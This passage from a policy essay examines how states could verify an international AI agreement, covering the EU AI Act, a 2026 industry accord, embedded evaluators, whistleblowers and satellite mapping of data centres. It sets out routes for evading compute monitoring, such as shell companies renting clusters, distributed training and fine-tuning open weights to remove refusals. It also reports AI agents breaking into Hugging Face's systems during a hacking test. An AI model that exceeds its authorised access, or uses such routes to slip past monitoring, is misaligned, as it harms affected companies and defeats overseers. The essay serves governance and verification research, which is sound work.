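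Chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported the treaty. Talks on an inspection protocol for biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspections would expose companies' trade secrets. I think AI companies are more like drug companies than chemical manufacturers in this respect, because so much of their value is information that an inspector could memorize.

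AI companies under inspection would need something to declare, such as a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, host processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec (2026) identifies this option in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, which examines 24 of the nuclear agency's tools and looks for AI equivalents. She rates the inventory's feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to compel companies to report. She is more hopeful about voluntary reports on computing use and outside audits, which resemble information that some states give the IAEA beyond what they are required to provide.

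The inventory may be more feasible than Krawec thinks, judging by how the chemical treaty works. National authorities, not the OPCW, compel companies to make declarations under national law, and the OPCW receives and checks those declarations. The two states in the running example could divide the work the same way without creating a world regulator, though each would still want its own inspectors to check the other's lists.

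### A law for every state

A company can avoid its own country's rules by working in a country that never joined the agreement. The UN Security Council faced a similar problem in 2004, after it emerged that a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to several governments. The Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials at home and at its borders. The resolution also binds states that haven't joined the treaties on these weapons.

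A similar resolution on AI could require every state that hosts large clusters to identify the people who rent them. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, so if they agreed, only Russia, Britain or France could veto it. But Resolution 1540 created a committee that studies reports from governments. The committee has no inspectors and can't impose penalties. Nearly every state has reported at least once. A committee can use these reports to confirm that a state has passed a law, but it learns much less about whether anyone enforces it.

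### Commitments that armed groups sign

Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, works with armed groups, which can't join treaties because they aren't states. A group that wants to renounce anti-personnel mines signs a Deed of Commitment, which the Canton of Geneva countersigns and keeps. The group promises to obey the ban, give its fighters the necessary orders and cooperate with monitoring, including visits to places that may be mined. Because governments worry about making rebels look legitimate, the deed includes a clause that signing doesn't change the group's legal status.

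Around fifty groups have signed this deed. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by 2019. In 2009, Geneva Call sent a mission to the Philippines to investigate claims that another signatory, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, had laid mines. Geneva Call can publicise a breach but can't punish one, so the deed works best with groups that care about their reputation or about the people living near the mines.

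A voluntary AI commitment could copy two features of the deed. Signatories renounce something specific that an outsider can check for, and they agree in advance to inspection by a named outsider.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other rules already in force to having a body above the state inspect AI companies directly. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026.

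The Commission normally begins by asking the developer for documents and information. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules, giving false information or refusing access.

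The Act already contains a duty much like the one in the running example. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the example's threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The duty also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer the model in the EU.

But a company that trains such a model and keeps it out of Europe has no duty to notify. The Act also excludes models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include many of the projects that rival states worry about most. Requests for information are useful only if developers answer truthfully. The Commission can punish a developer for understating its FLOP, but only if somebody discovers the lie, and the Act doesn't provide network taps or a sealed cluster for detecting it.

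### The White House Accord

Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models in 2025. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the American alternative, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026, together with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Stan notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. As two of the largest companies renting out AI chips, they would be among the best placed to report what other developers do.

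Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, under which each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

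Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, applies a lawyer's test to the Accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" have the four kinds of control, and Martin says government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show such a statement to be false. The firmer "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. He also argues that the Accord doesn't change the companies' incentives, since spending on safety makes business sense only if it pays as well as spending on more capable models.

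I think Martin is slightly too hard on the Accord's wording. The Accord ends by stating that the companies are committed to implementing the controls, so a company that never hired an auditor would plainly have broken that commitment. What would count as a bad audit is much less clear. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't say who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the Accord.

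Other critics found similar gaps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method. Luiza Jarovsky, a researcher cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, objected that the Accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still decide how much oversight they receive.

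The signatories haven't claimed that the Accord is a finished system. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that innovation and safety didn't conflict, according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more guarded, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". It also noted that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had previously promised to.

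The Accord has since become a little easier to check. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for making sure that its models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then too. In January, outsiders should be able to find out whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor, but the dates alone won't show how competent the auditors are.

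None of this would help the two states in the running example. The Accord doesn't require anyone to declare a training run, and the auditors report to the companies' boards. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the US government voluntary access to certain frontier models for a cybersecurity review, up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. A Chinese official would learn nothing from these arrangements unless the Americans chose to tell her.

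### A shell company and a rented cluster

A company that wants to avoid declaring a run might not use its own chips at all. Suppose a developer in one of the two states sets up a shell company abroad. The shell rents 33,000 H200s in a third country for 90 days:

- 33,000 x 4 x 10^14 = 1.32 x 10^19 FLOP per second
- 90 days = 7.8 x 10^6 seconds
- 1.32 x 10^19 x 7.8 x 10^6 = about 1.03 x 10^26 FLOP

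This is just above the threshold. Renting the chips would cost about $178 million, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip per hour. Several parties would have some evidence of the run, but perhaps none would have enough to identify the developer and show what it did.

| Party | What it could know | What it probably wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The shell's name and bank, the number of chips, the hours, power use and amount of traffic | Who controls the shell, and exactly what the chips computed |
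| Host state | Where the data centre is, which chips it imported, and any records it can make the provider hand over | Who controls a shell registered elsewhere |
| Developer's home state | The developer's owners, staff, tax returns and large payments abroad | What happened on chips in another country |

The provider can report that its customer could have crossed the threshold without reading any of the customer's data. It multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed and the length of the rental, which gives about 2.6 x 10^26 FLOP. The home state can trace the payments. A verifier needs both the compute estimate and the payment trail to connect the run with the developer.

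Reporting requirements would bring cloud providers' records together. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. An agreement should set its reporting threshold well below its training limit. Otherwise, the shell company could rent half of its chips from each of two providers, and neither would see more than about 5 x 10^25 FLOP. If providers had to report every customer above 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need at least eleven accounts to avoid being reported, and somebody would have to compare the reports for common owners.

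Providers should also report a large order before the customer starts to use it. If they reported monthly, the first report would arrive when the 90-day run was a third complete. If the shell had rented 100,000 chips, the run would have finished before that report.

Suppose the run comes to light anyway. Under the usual rules of international law, which a UN commission set out in 2001, a company's actions don't count as the state's unless the state directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. Proving that a government directed a secret training run would be very difficult. If the agreement includes reporting duties, investigators can ask easier questions:

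- If the provider never reported the order, it broke the host state's law.
- If the host state received the report and didn't pass it on, the host state is at fault.
- If the home state received the report and didn't investigate, it broke the agreement, whether or not it had planned the run.
- If everybody did their duty but the developer had lied about who owned the shell, most of the blame falls on the developer.

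This works less well if the host state never joined the agreement. In that case, chip exporters could make reporting a condition of sale, much as Nvidia now requires location software from some of its partners, or the Security Council could impose the duty to report on everyone. It also works badly if the home state set up the shell itself, because its investigators would find nothing and the rival would have to rely on the provider's records and its own intelligence.

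### One run at many small sites

A developer can also avoid large clusters. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results roughly once a second, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes to the weights. Each group then continues from the combined version.

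This greatly reduces the traffic between groups. Sending the terabyte of weights in a 500-billion-weight model once an hour requires a connection of 2.2 billion bits a second, which a commercial data centre can easily provide. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could therefore replace the cluster in the running example and, if they lost no efficiency, would also finish the run in about 29 days. Each site would use about 5 megawatts, half the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Scher and Thiergart also use 5,000 chips as an example, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

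They suggest limiting the connections between chips instead of inspecting the work. A site might divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and a link to the outside that could carry text but would be too slow for the updates that training requires. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code. At the efficiency assumed in the running example, an isolated group of 128 H200s would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But it could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 in about seven and a half months, so that agreement would require smaller groups.

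The limit would also have to be very tight. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, a group of 128 chips needs to send about one megabyte a second to serve its customers. A terabyte update would take more than 11 days at that speed, but some recent methods compress updates about a hundredfold, which would cut the time to less than three hours. I wouldn't rely on this approach without also checking a sample of the outgoing traffic to confirm that it was text.

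### Volunteers and their computers

Some developers already train models over the internet with chips that belong to different people. In November 2024 the American company Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, with contributors on three continents. It was trained on a trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, training took about 6 x 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights from 2026, came from one of the largest publicly documented runs of this kind. That run used about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 5 x 10^23 FLOP by the same rule.

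That is about a two-hundredth of the threshold in the running example but half of the MIRI draft's limit. It is also far above the level at which the draft requires approval. Contributors to both projects mostly used data-centre chips. Home computers are slower, and a good one might manage 2 x 10^13 useful FLOP per second. For 10,000 of them:

- 10,000 x 2 x 10^13 = 2 x 10^17 FLOP per second
- 10^26 / (2 x 10^17) = 5 x 10^8 seconds
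- 5 x 10^8 / 86,400 = about 5,800 days, or 16 years

Even this is optimistic, because it leaves out the connections between machines. At 20 million bits a second, a home connection would take more than four days to upload a terabyte. Training a model with 500 billion weights takes about 8 terabytes of memory, and a good home graphics card has perhaps 24 gigabytes. More than 300 machines would therefore have to share each copy of the model and constantly exchange results. Volunteers would do better to train a much smaller model.

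Better algorithms make this less reassuring. The table shows how long the same 10,000 machines would take to match the ability of today's 10^26 FLOP model if they started later and the computation required fell each year to a third of the previous year's level, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Start | Computation needed | Time on 10,000 home machines |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 FLOP | 16 years |
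| In 2 years | 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP | 21 months |
| In 3 years | 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP | 7 months |
| In 4 years | 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP | 10 weeks |

The group would finish sooner by waiting four years than by starting today. It would still be far behind the leading companies, which benefit from the same algorithms. But an agreement may be meant to keep a particular ability out of most people's hands, and that ability is still dangerous when someone else has a better model. The table is only an extrapolation, and progress would slow if a research ban like the one in the MIRI draft succeeded.

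### Changing a model that anyone can download

A small group may not need to train a model from scratch, because developers have published the weights of some very capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 x 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from that computation without having to repeat it.

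Fine-tuning takes much less computation. Training a model with 100 billion weights on another 100 million tokens takes about 6 x 10^19 FLOP, which a single server with eight H200s could do in a little over five hours. That could be enough to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, and any computation threshold low enough to cover it would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary research.

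The EU's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. This is a sensible way to decide who has to write the documentation, but it misses small changes that are dangerous. The states could include the original training computation in every modified version's total, but then a student who fine-tuned a large model on her own computer might have to file a declaration with two governments.

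The last practical time to check a model is before its developer publishes the weights. Testers can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that the fine-tuned model remained below the company's threshold for high risk. An agreement could require such a test and let outsiders repeat it. The result wouldn't cover fine-tuning methods invented later, when the developer could no longer recall the weights.

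### What it would cost to watch everyone

Baker and colleagues limit their plan to large-scale work, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities, but they want verifiers to look for large, decentralised collections of chips. They also warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

Monitoring home computers would not be worthwhile even for someone who cared little about privacy, because almost all the alarms would be false. Suppose 100 million home computers have suitable graphics cards, and 10,000 of them belong to a forbidden project. If a program on every machine detected all 10,000 but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the authorities would receive about a million false alarms. Only about one flagged household in a hundred would be involved, but the authorities would have to search the other 99 too, or at least look at what their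 computers had been doing.

The computer's owner would also have to be unable to remove the program, and the program would have to distinguish AI training from video games, film editing and scientific work. A government could use the same program to look for banned books. In many countries, courts would probably reject monitoring on this scale without evidence against particular people, since even a chemical company can insist on a warrant.

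A volunteer project can be monitored more cheaply than by keeping a registry of graphics cards. It has to recruit thousands of strangers, so it can hardly keep its existence secret, and an investigator can join with one computer. She would receive the software and probably some of the weights, and she could estimate the total computation from the project's records of who had contributed. A willing project could also sign something like Geneva Call's deed, agreeing to limit its FLOP and let monitors check the records. These methods wouldn't catch a criminal who hijacked 10,000 computers, but police already look for networks of hijacked computers and don't need the registry to do it.

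## Auditors, whistleblowers and independent investigators as monitors

An investigator who joins a volunteer training project with one computer doesn't have to work for a government. Arms control researchers call this kind of help societal verification, in which private citizens and groups watch for treaty breaches and report what they find. Most of it is monitoring rather than verification, despite the name. People who use Kimi's Vendor Verifier to test the companies they buy from already do a commercial version of it.

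### From "inspection by the people" to the Landmine Monitor

The idea of asking citizens to report treaty violations is nearly as old as nuclear arms control. *Inspection for Disarmament*, a 1958 study edited by Seymour Melman of Columbia University, examined how states might evade a disarmament treaty. It discussed "inspection by the people" and included an opinion poll on whether ordinary people would report secret bomb-making. In 1993 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every member to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. He expected scientists and engineers to be especially useful because they would recognise forbidden work.

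The best working example is the monitoring of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty requires its members to report every year on their stockpiles and minefields, and lets them ask for a fact-finding mission, but it created no inspectorate. In 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private organisations, set up what is now the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Its researchers, most of whom live in the countries they cover, compare governments' declarations with other evidence, and an editorial team checks their work before publication.

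Neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the later treaty on cluster munitions gives the Monitor any powers. It can't enter a military base or demand documents, and its findings don't bind anyone. But no official body does the same job, so the Monitor has become the de facto monitoring system for both treaties. Most of its researchers are also campaigners, so an accused government can easily respond that they are biased.

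Reports by non-state actors can still have results. In 2013, journalists and Human Rights Watch reported that Yemeni government forces had laid mines near the capital during the 2011 uprising. Yemen's government admitted the violation that November, even though no inspector had visited.

AI is harder to monitor than landmines, which injure people and which villagers can often point out to a researcher. An undeclared training run causes no injuries at the time, and nearly all the witnesses work for the developer or the data centre. A private monitor therefore needs access to the company, a source inside it or some visible trace of the building.

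### What audit laws and pledges have produced

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in the running example. It requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a clause that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. The Decoder describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. It reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, no longer considers such laws enough and wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers including cyberattacks and loss of control. He also wants a government agency that can block models posing unacceptable risks.

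On 12 September 2026, Amodei also made a commitment that didn't depend on legislation: Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

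This would be a big change from testing finished models. An evaluator who works in the building for a year could notice a training run the company had left out of its declaration, which is roughly what AVERI expects of an AAL-3 audit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer.

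Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

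OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic, using the terms the parties announced.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run in the first phase |
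| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff contacts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the insides of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge. None of the four partners will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that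 no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees.

The rule on interviews limits what Apollo can report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard failed. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work an essential part of the deal. The right is useful because repeated refusals would look bad, but readers would still not learn what the engineer had said.

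All these assignments concern the safety of models and the practices around them. Nobody has announced an evaluator to compare a company's training runs with a list the company has declared. An agreement between states could add that task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed a law that would include embedded evaluators.

### What METR could and couldn't say about Anthropic

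METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what deep access can produce. The study began before the September pledge and is separate from it. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

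Some of the conclusions were awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR found that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR evidently felt able to disagree with Anthropic even though it depends on the company for access.

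Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and lists what METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

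That excuse is reasonable and would apply to almost any serious audit. An American reader who knows METR's record may accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence, but a Chinese official would be asked to trust an American nonprofit's summary of an American company's secrets. The United States and China would do better to put evaluators from both countries on the same team, or to repeat the decisive calculations on a sealed cluster.

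### Six days at OpenAI

METR has also investigated an incident after it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Three people carried out the inquiry, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They couldn't read everything in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing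 key details. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but these criticisms come from the investigators.

Investigators in an inquiry like this already know that something happened and roughly where to look. Such an inquiry reveals much less about incidents that nobody has reported. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California has sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the allegation is true, the six-day inquiry into the most famous incident left many others to investigate.

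OpenAI admitted its investigators voluntarily, but a company with more to hide might refuse. States could therefore settle the terms of access beforehand. The agreement could require a developer to preserve its logs as soon as it learns of an incident, admit investigators within a few days and let them stay until they have finished.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it the access and free use of their models that it needs for its research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and they may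 not choose one again if it embarrasses them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there had to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

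An AI agreement could copy all of this. Companies would pay into a fund, the verifier would assign auditors by lot, and a second team would repeat part of each audit. But few organisations can assess a frontier model, and several of them already work with the companies. Drawing lots among so few candidates, some with conflicts of interest, would be a weak safeguard, so the states would need to train more auditors first.

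### Whistleblowers and the law

Employees may see things that a company hides from its auditors. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the options closest to ready, since they need no new technology. The programmes' effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

Whistleblower protection in the United States depends on the state and on what the person reports. California protects employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities, and its SB 53 also protects staff who manage catastrophic risks, even if the danger they report doesn't break a law. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers nationally. But someone who gave a company's trade secrets to a foreign government could go to prison for up to 15 years, and a report to an international inspectorate with Chinese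 members might carry the same risk.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive forbids employers from punishing people who report breaches of many EU laws. It has covered the AI Act since August 2026. If an employer dismisses someone after a report, it must prove it had another reason. The European Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports online. The directive doesn't override national rules on classified information, so it would do little to protect someone on a military project.

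China encourages people to report companies to the government, and its market regulators offer rewards of up to one million yuan. Reporting to a foreign organisation is riskier, because giving it state secrets can lead to life imprisonment. Warning people inside the country can also be dangerous. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about what turned out to be the new coronavirus.

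These laws mostly help people report a company to its own government. If the government itself is cheating, its employees need somewhere else to report it.

### How an international channel could work

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest offering whistleblowers secure and anonymous reporting, legal support, job protection, cross-border cooperation and payment for information that proves correct. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

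Combined with Rotblat's proposal, these ideas could produce a channel like this for the running example:

1. Both states pass laws that allow anyone to tell an international office about a short list of facts, such as an undeclared training run or chips missing from the register. Secrecy laws and employment contracts don't apply to those facts.
2. During each visit to a declared site, inspectors interview some randomly chosen employees in private. A meeting with an inspector then doesn't mark anyone as an informant.
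3. The office compares a report with evidence it already has, such as power records and the list of chips. It doesn't tell either government who spoke.
4. If the report seems credible, inspectors visit the site as part of a larger batch of inspections, so that the timing doesn't reveal the source.
5. If they confirm the violation, the office pays the whistleblower and helps her family to move abroad if necessary.

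Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews partly because a determined state could physically or digitally stop its employees from contacting the office. Interviews wouldn't help at a secret site, which inspectors don't know they should visit. Some whistleblowers will also be severely punished, whatever protections the agreement includes. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

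### How many insiders can keep a secret

Suppose each of n people who know about a violation has a probability q of reporting it, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one reports it is:

1 - (1 - q)^n

If each person has a 2% chance of reporting, then:

- with 100 insiders, 1 - 0.98^100 = 87%
- with 20 insiders, 1 - 0.98^20 = 33%

A cheat's obvious response is to involve fewer people, which Wasil and colleagues list among the ways to defeat whistleblower programmes. Only people who know that the work is forbidden count towards n, so an electrician who thinks a secret data centre serves an ordinary bank would not count. Automating the research would also reduce n.

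The 2% chance of reporting also has to refer to a period. If it is the chance within a year, the chance that at least one of 100 insiders reports during the 29 days of the example run is only about 15%. Preparations take longer than the run, which gives insiders more time to report, and a report afterwards is still useful, but the verifier shouldn't count on hearing in time to stop the training.

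The formula's greatest weakness is that it assumes each person decides independently whether to speak up. A government staffs a secret project with people who believe in the project, have passed security checks and have families it can threaten. Because everyone is selected in the same way and faces the same threats, if one person stays silent, the others probably will too.

Suppose the verifier doesn't know how well the government has chosen. There is a 50% chance that it chose well, so each insider has a 0.1% chance of reporting, and a 50% chance that it chose badly, so each has a 3.9% chance. The average is still 2%. But the chance of a report from 100 insiders is now:

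0.5 x (1 - 0.999^100) + 0.5 x (1 - 0.961^100) = 54%

Adding people helps less than before. With 1,000 insiders the independent formula gives almost 100%, while this version gives 82%.

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is a warning against optimism about whistleblowers. It employed tens of thousands of people and broke a treaty that the Soviet Union had helped to write. The West learned the programme's true scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989, well over a decade after the treaty took effect. If just 1,000 of those people had known the truth and each had independently had a 2% chance of telling the West, the chance that none of them would do so would have been about two in a billion.

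AI companies are more promising places for whistleblowers than Soviet institutes were, because AI researchers often change employers and many have friends at rival companies. But how an employer treats people who talk to outsiders affects whether others will do so. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face inquiry, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the researchers' former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

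### Maps made from public evidence

Outside investigators don't need the company's permission or a source inside it. Wasil and colleagues mention the Open Nuclear Network, a private group that used commercial satellite images to show new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Researchers map data centres in a similar way.

Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and company announcements. Images taken months apart show when a building went up and when its cooling equipment arrived. Permits can be more precise, because an American data centre often needs official approval for its backup generators, and the application lists their number and size. Epoch AI then estimates how much power the site can use and how many chips that power would support.

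The estimates are rough. In an invented example, if an image shows 50 cooling units that could each remove between 1.5 and 2.5 megawatts of heat, the site might hold between 75,000 and 125,000 H100-equivalents, before any allowance for spare units. The difference of 50,000 chips would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months. A verifier can use a map like this to decide where to send inspectors, but not as a substitute for counting the chips.

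Coverage is limited as well, since Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of frontier AI chips to a building. A state hiding a cluster would avoid filing permits or announcing the project, so the method works best on companies that aren't hiding anything. It can still expose a false declaration. If a state declared 40,000 chips at a site whose permits and cooling suggested 100,000, anyone could challenge the declared number.

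### Should more people take part?

Private monitors make it harder for one government to control the evidence. Few states have good spy satellites, and those that do often refuse to show their evidence because it would reveal their methods. Other countries then have to trust an accusation from an interested party. Anyone can buy the same commercial satellite images that Epoch AI uses and check its estimates. Private groups are also sometimes the first to find something, or at least to make it public. In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the nuclear site at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited it a few months later.

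That group wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, and partisan sources can be wrong. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to help justify its 2003 invasion of Iraq, and he later admitted he had invented it. An agreement should therefore treat a private report, like a power alarm, as a reason to investigate. The office that receives the report should check it against other evidence before anyone publicly accuses a state. A group could still publish on its own, but states can agree not to act on its claim until inspectors have examined it.

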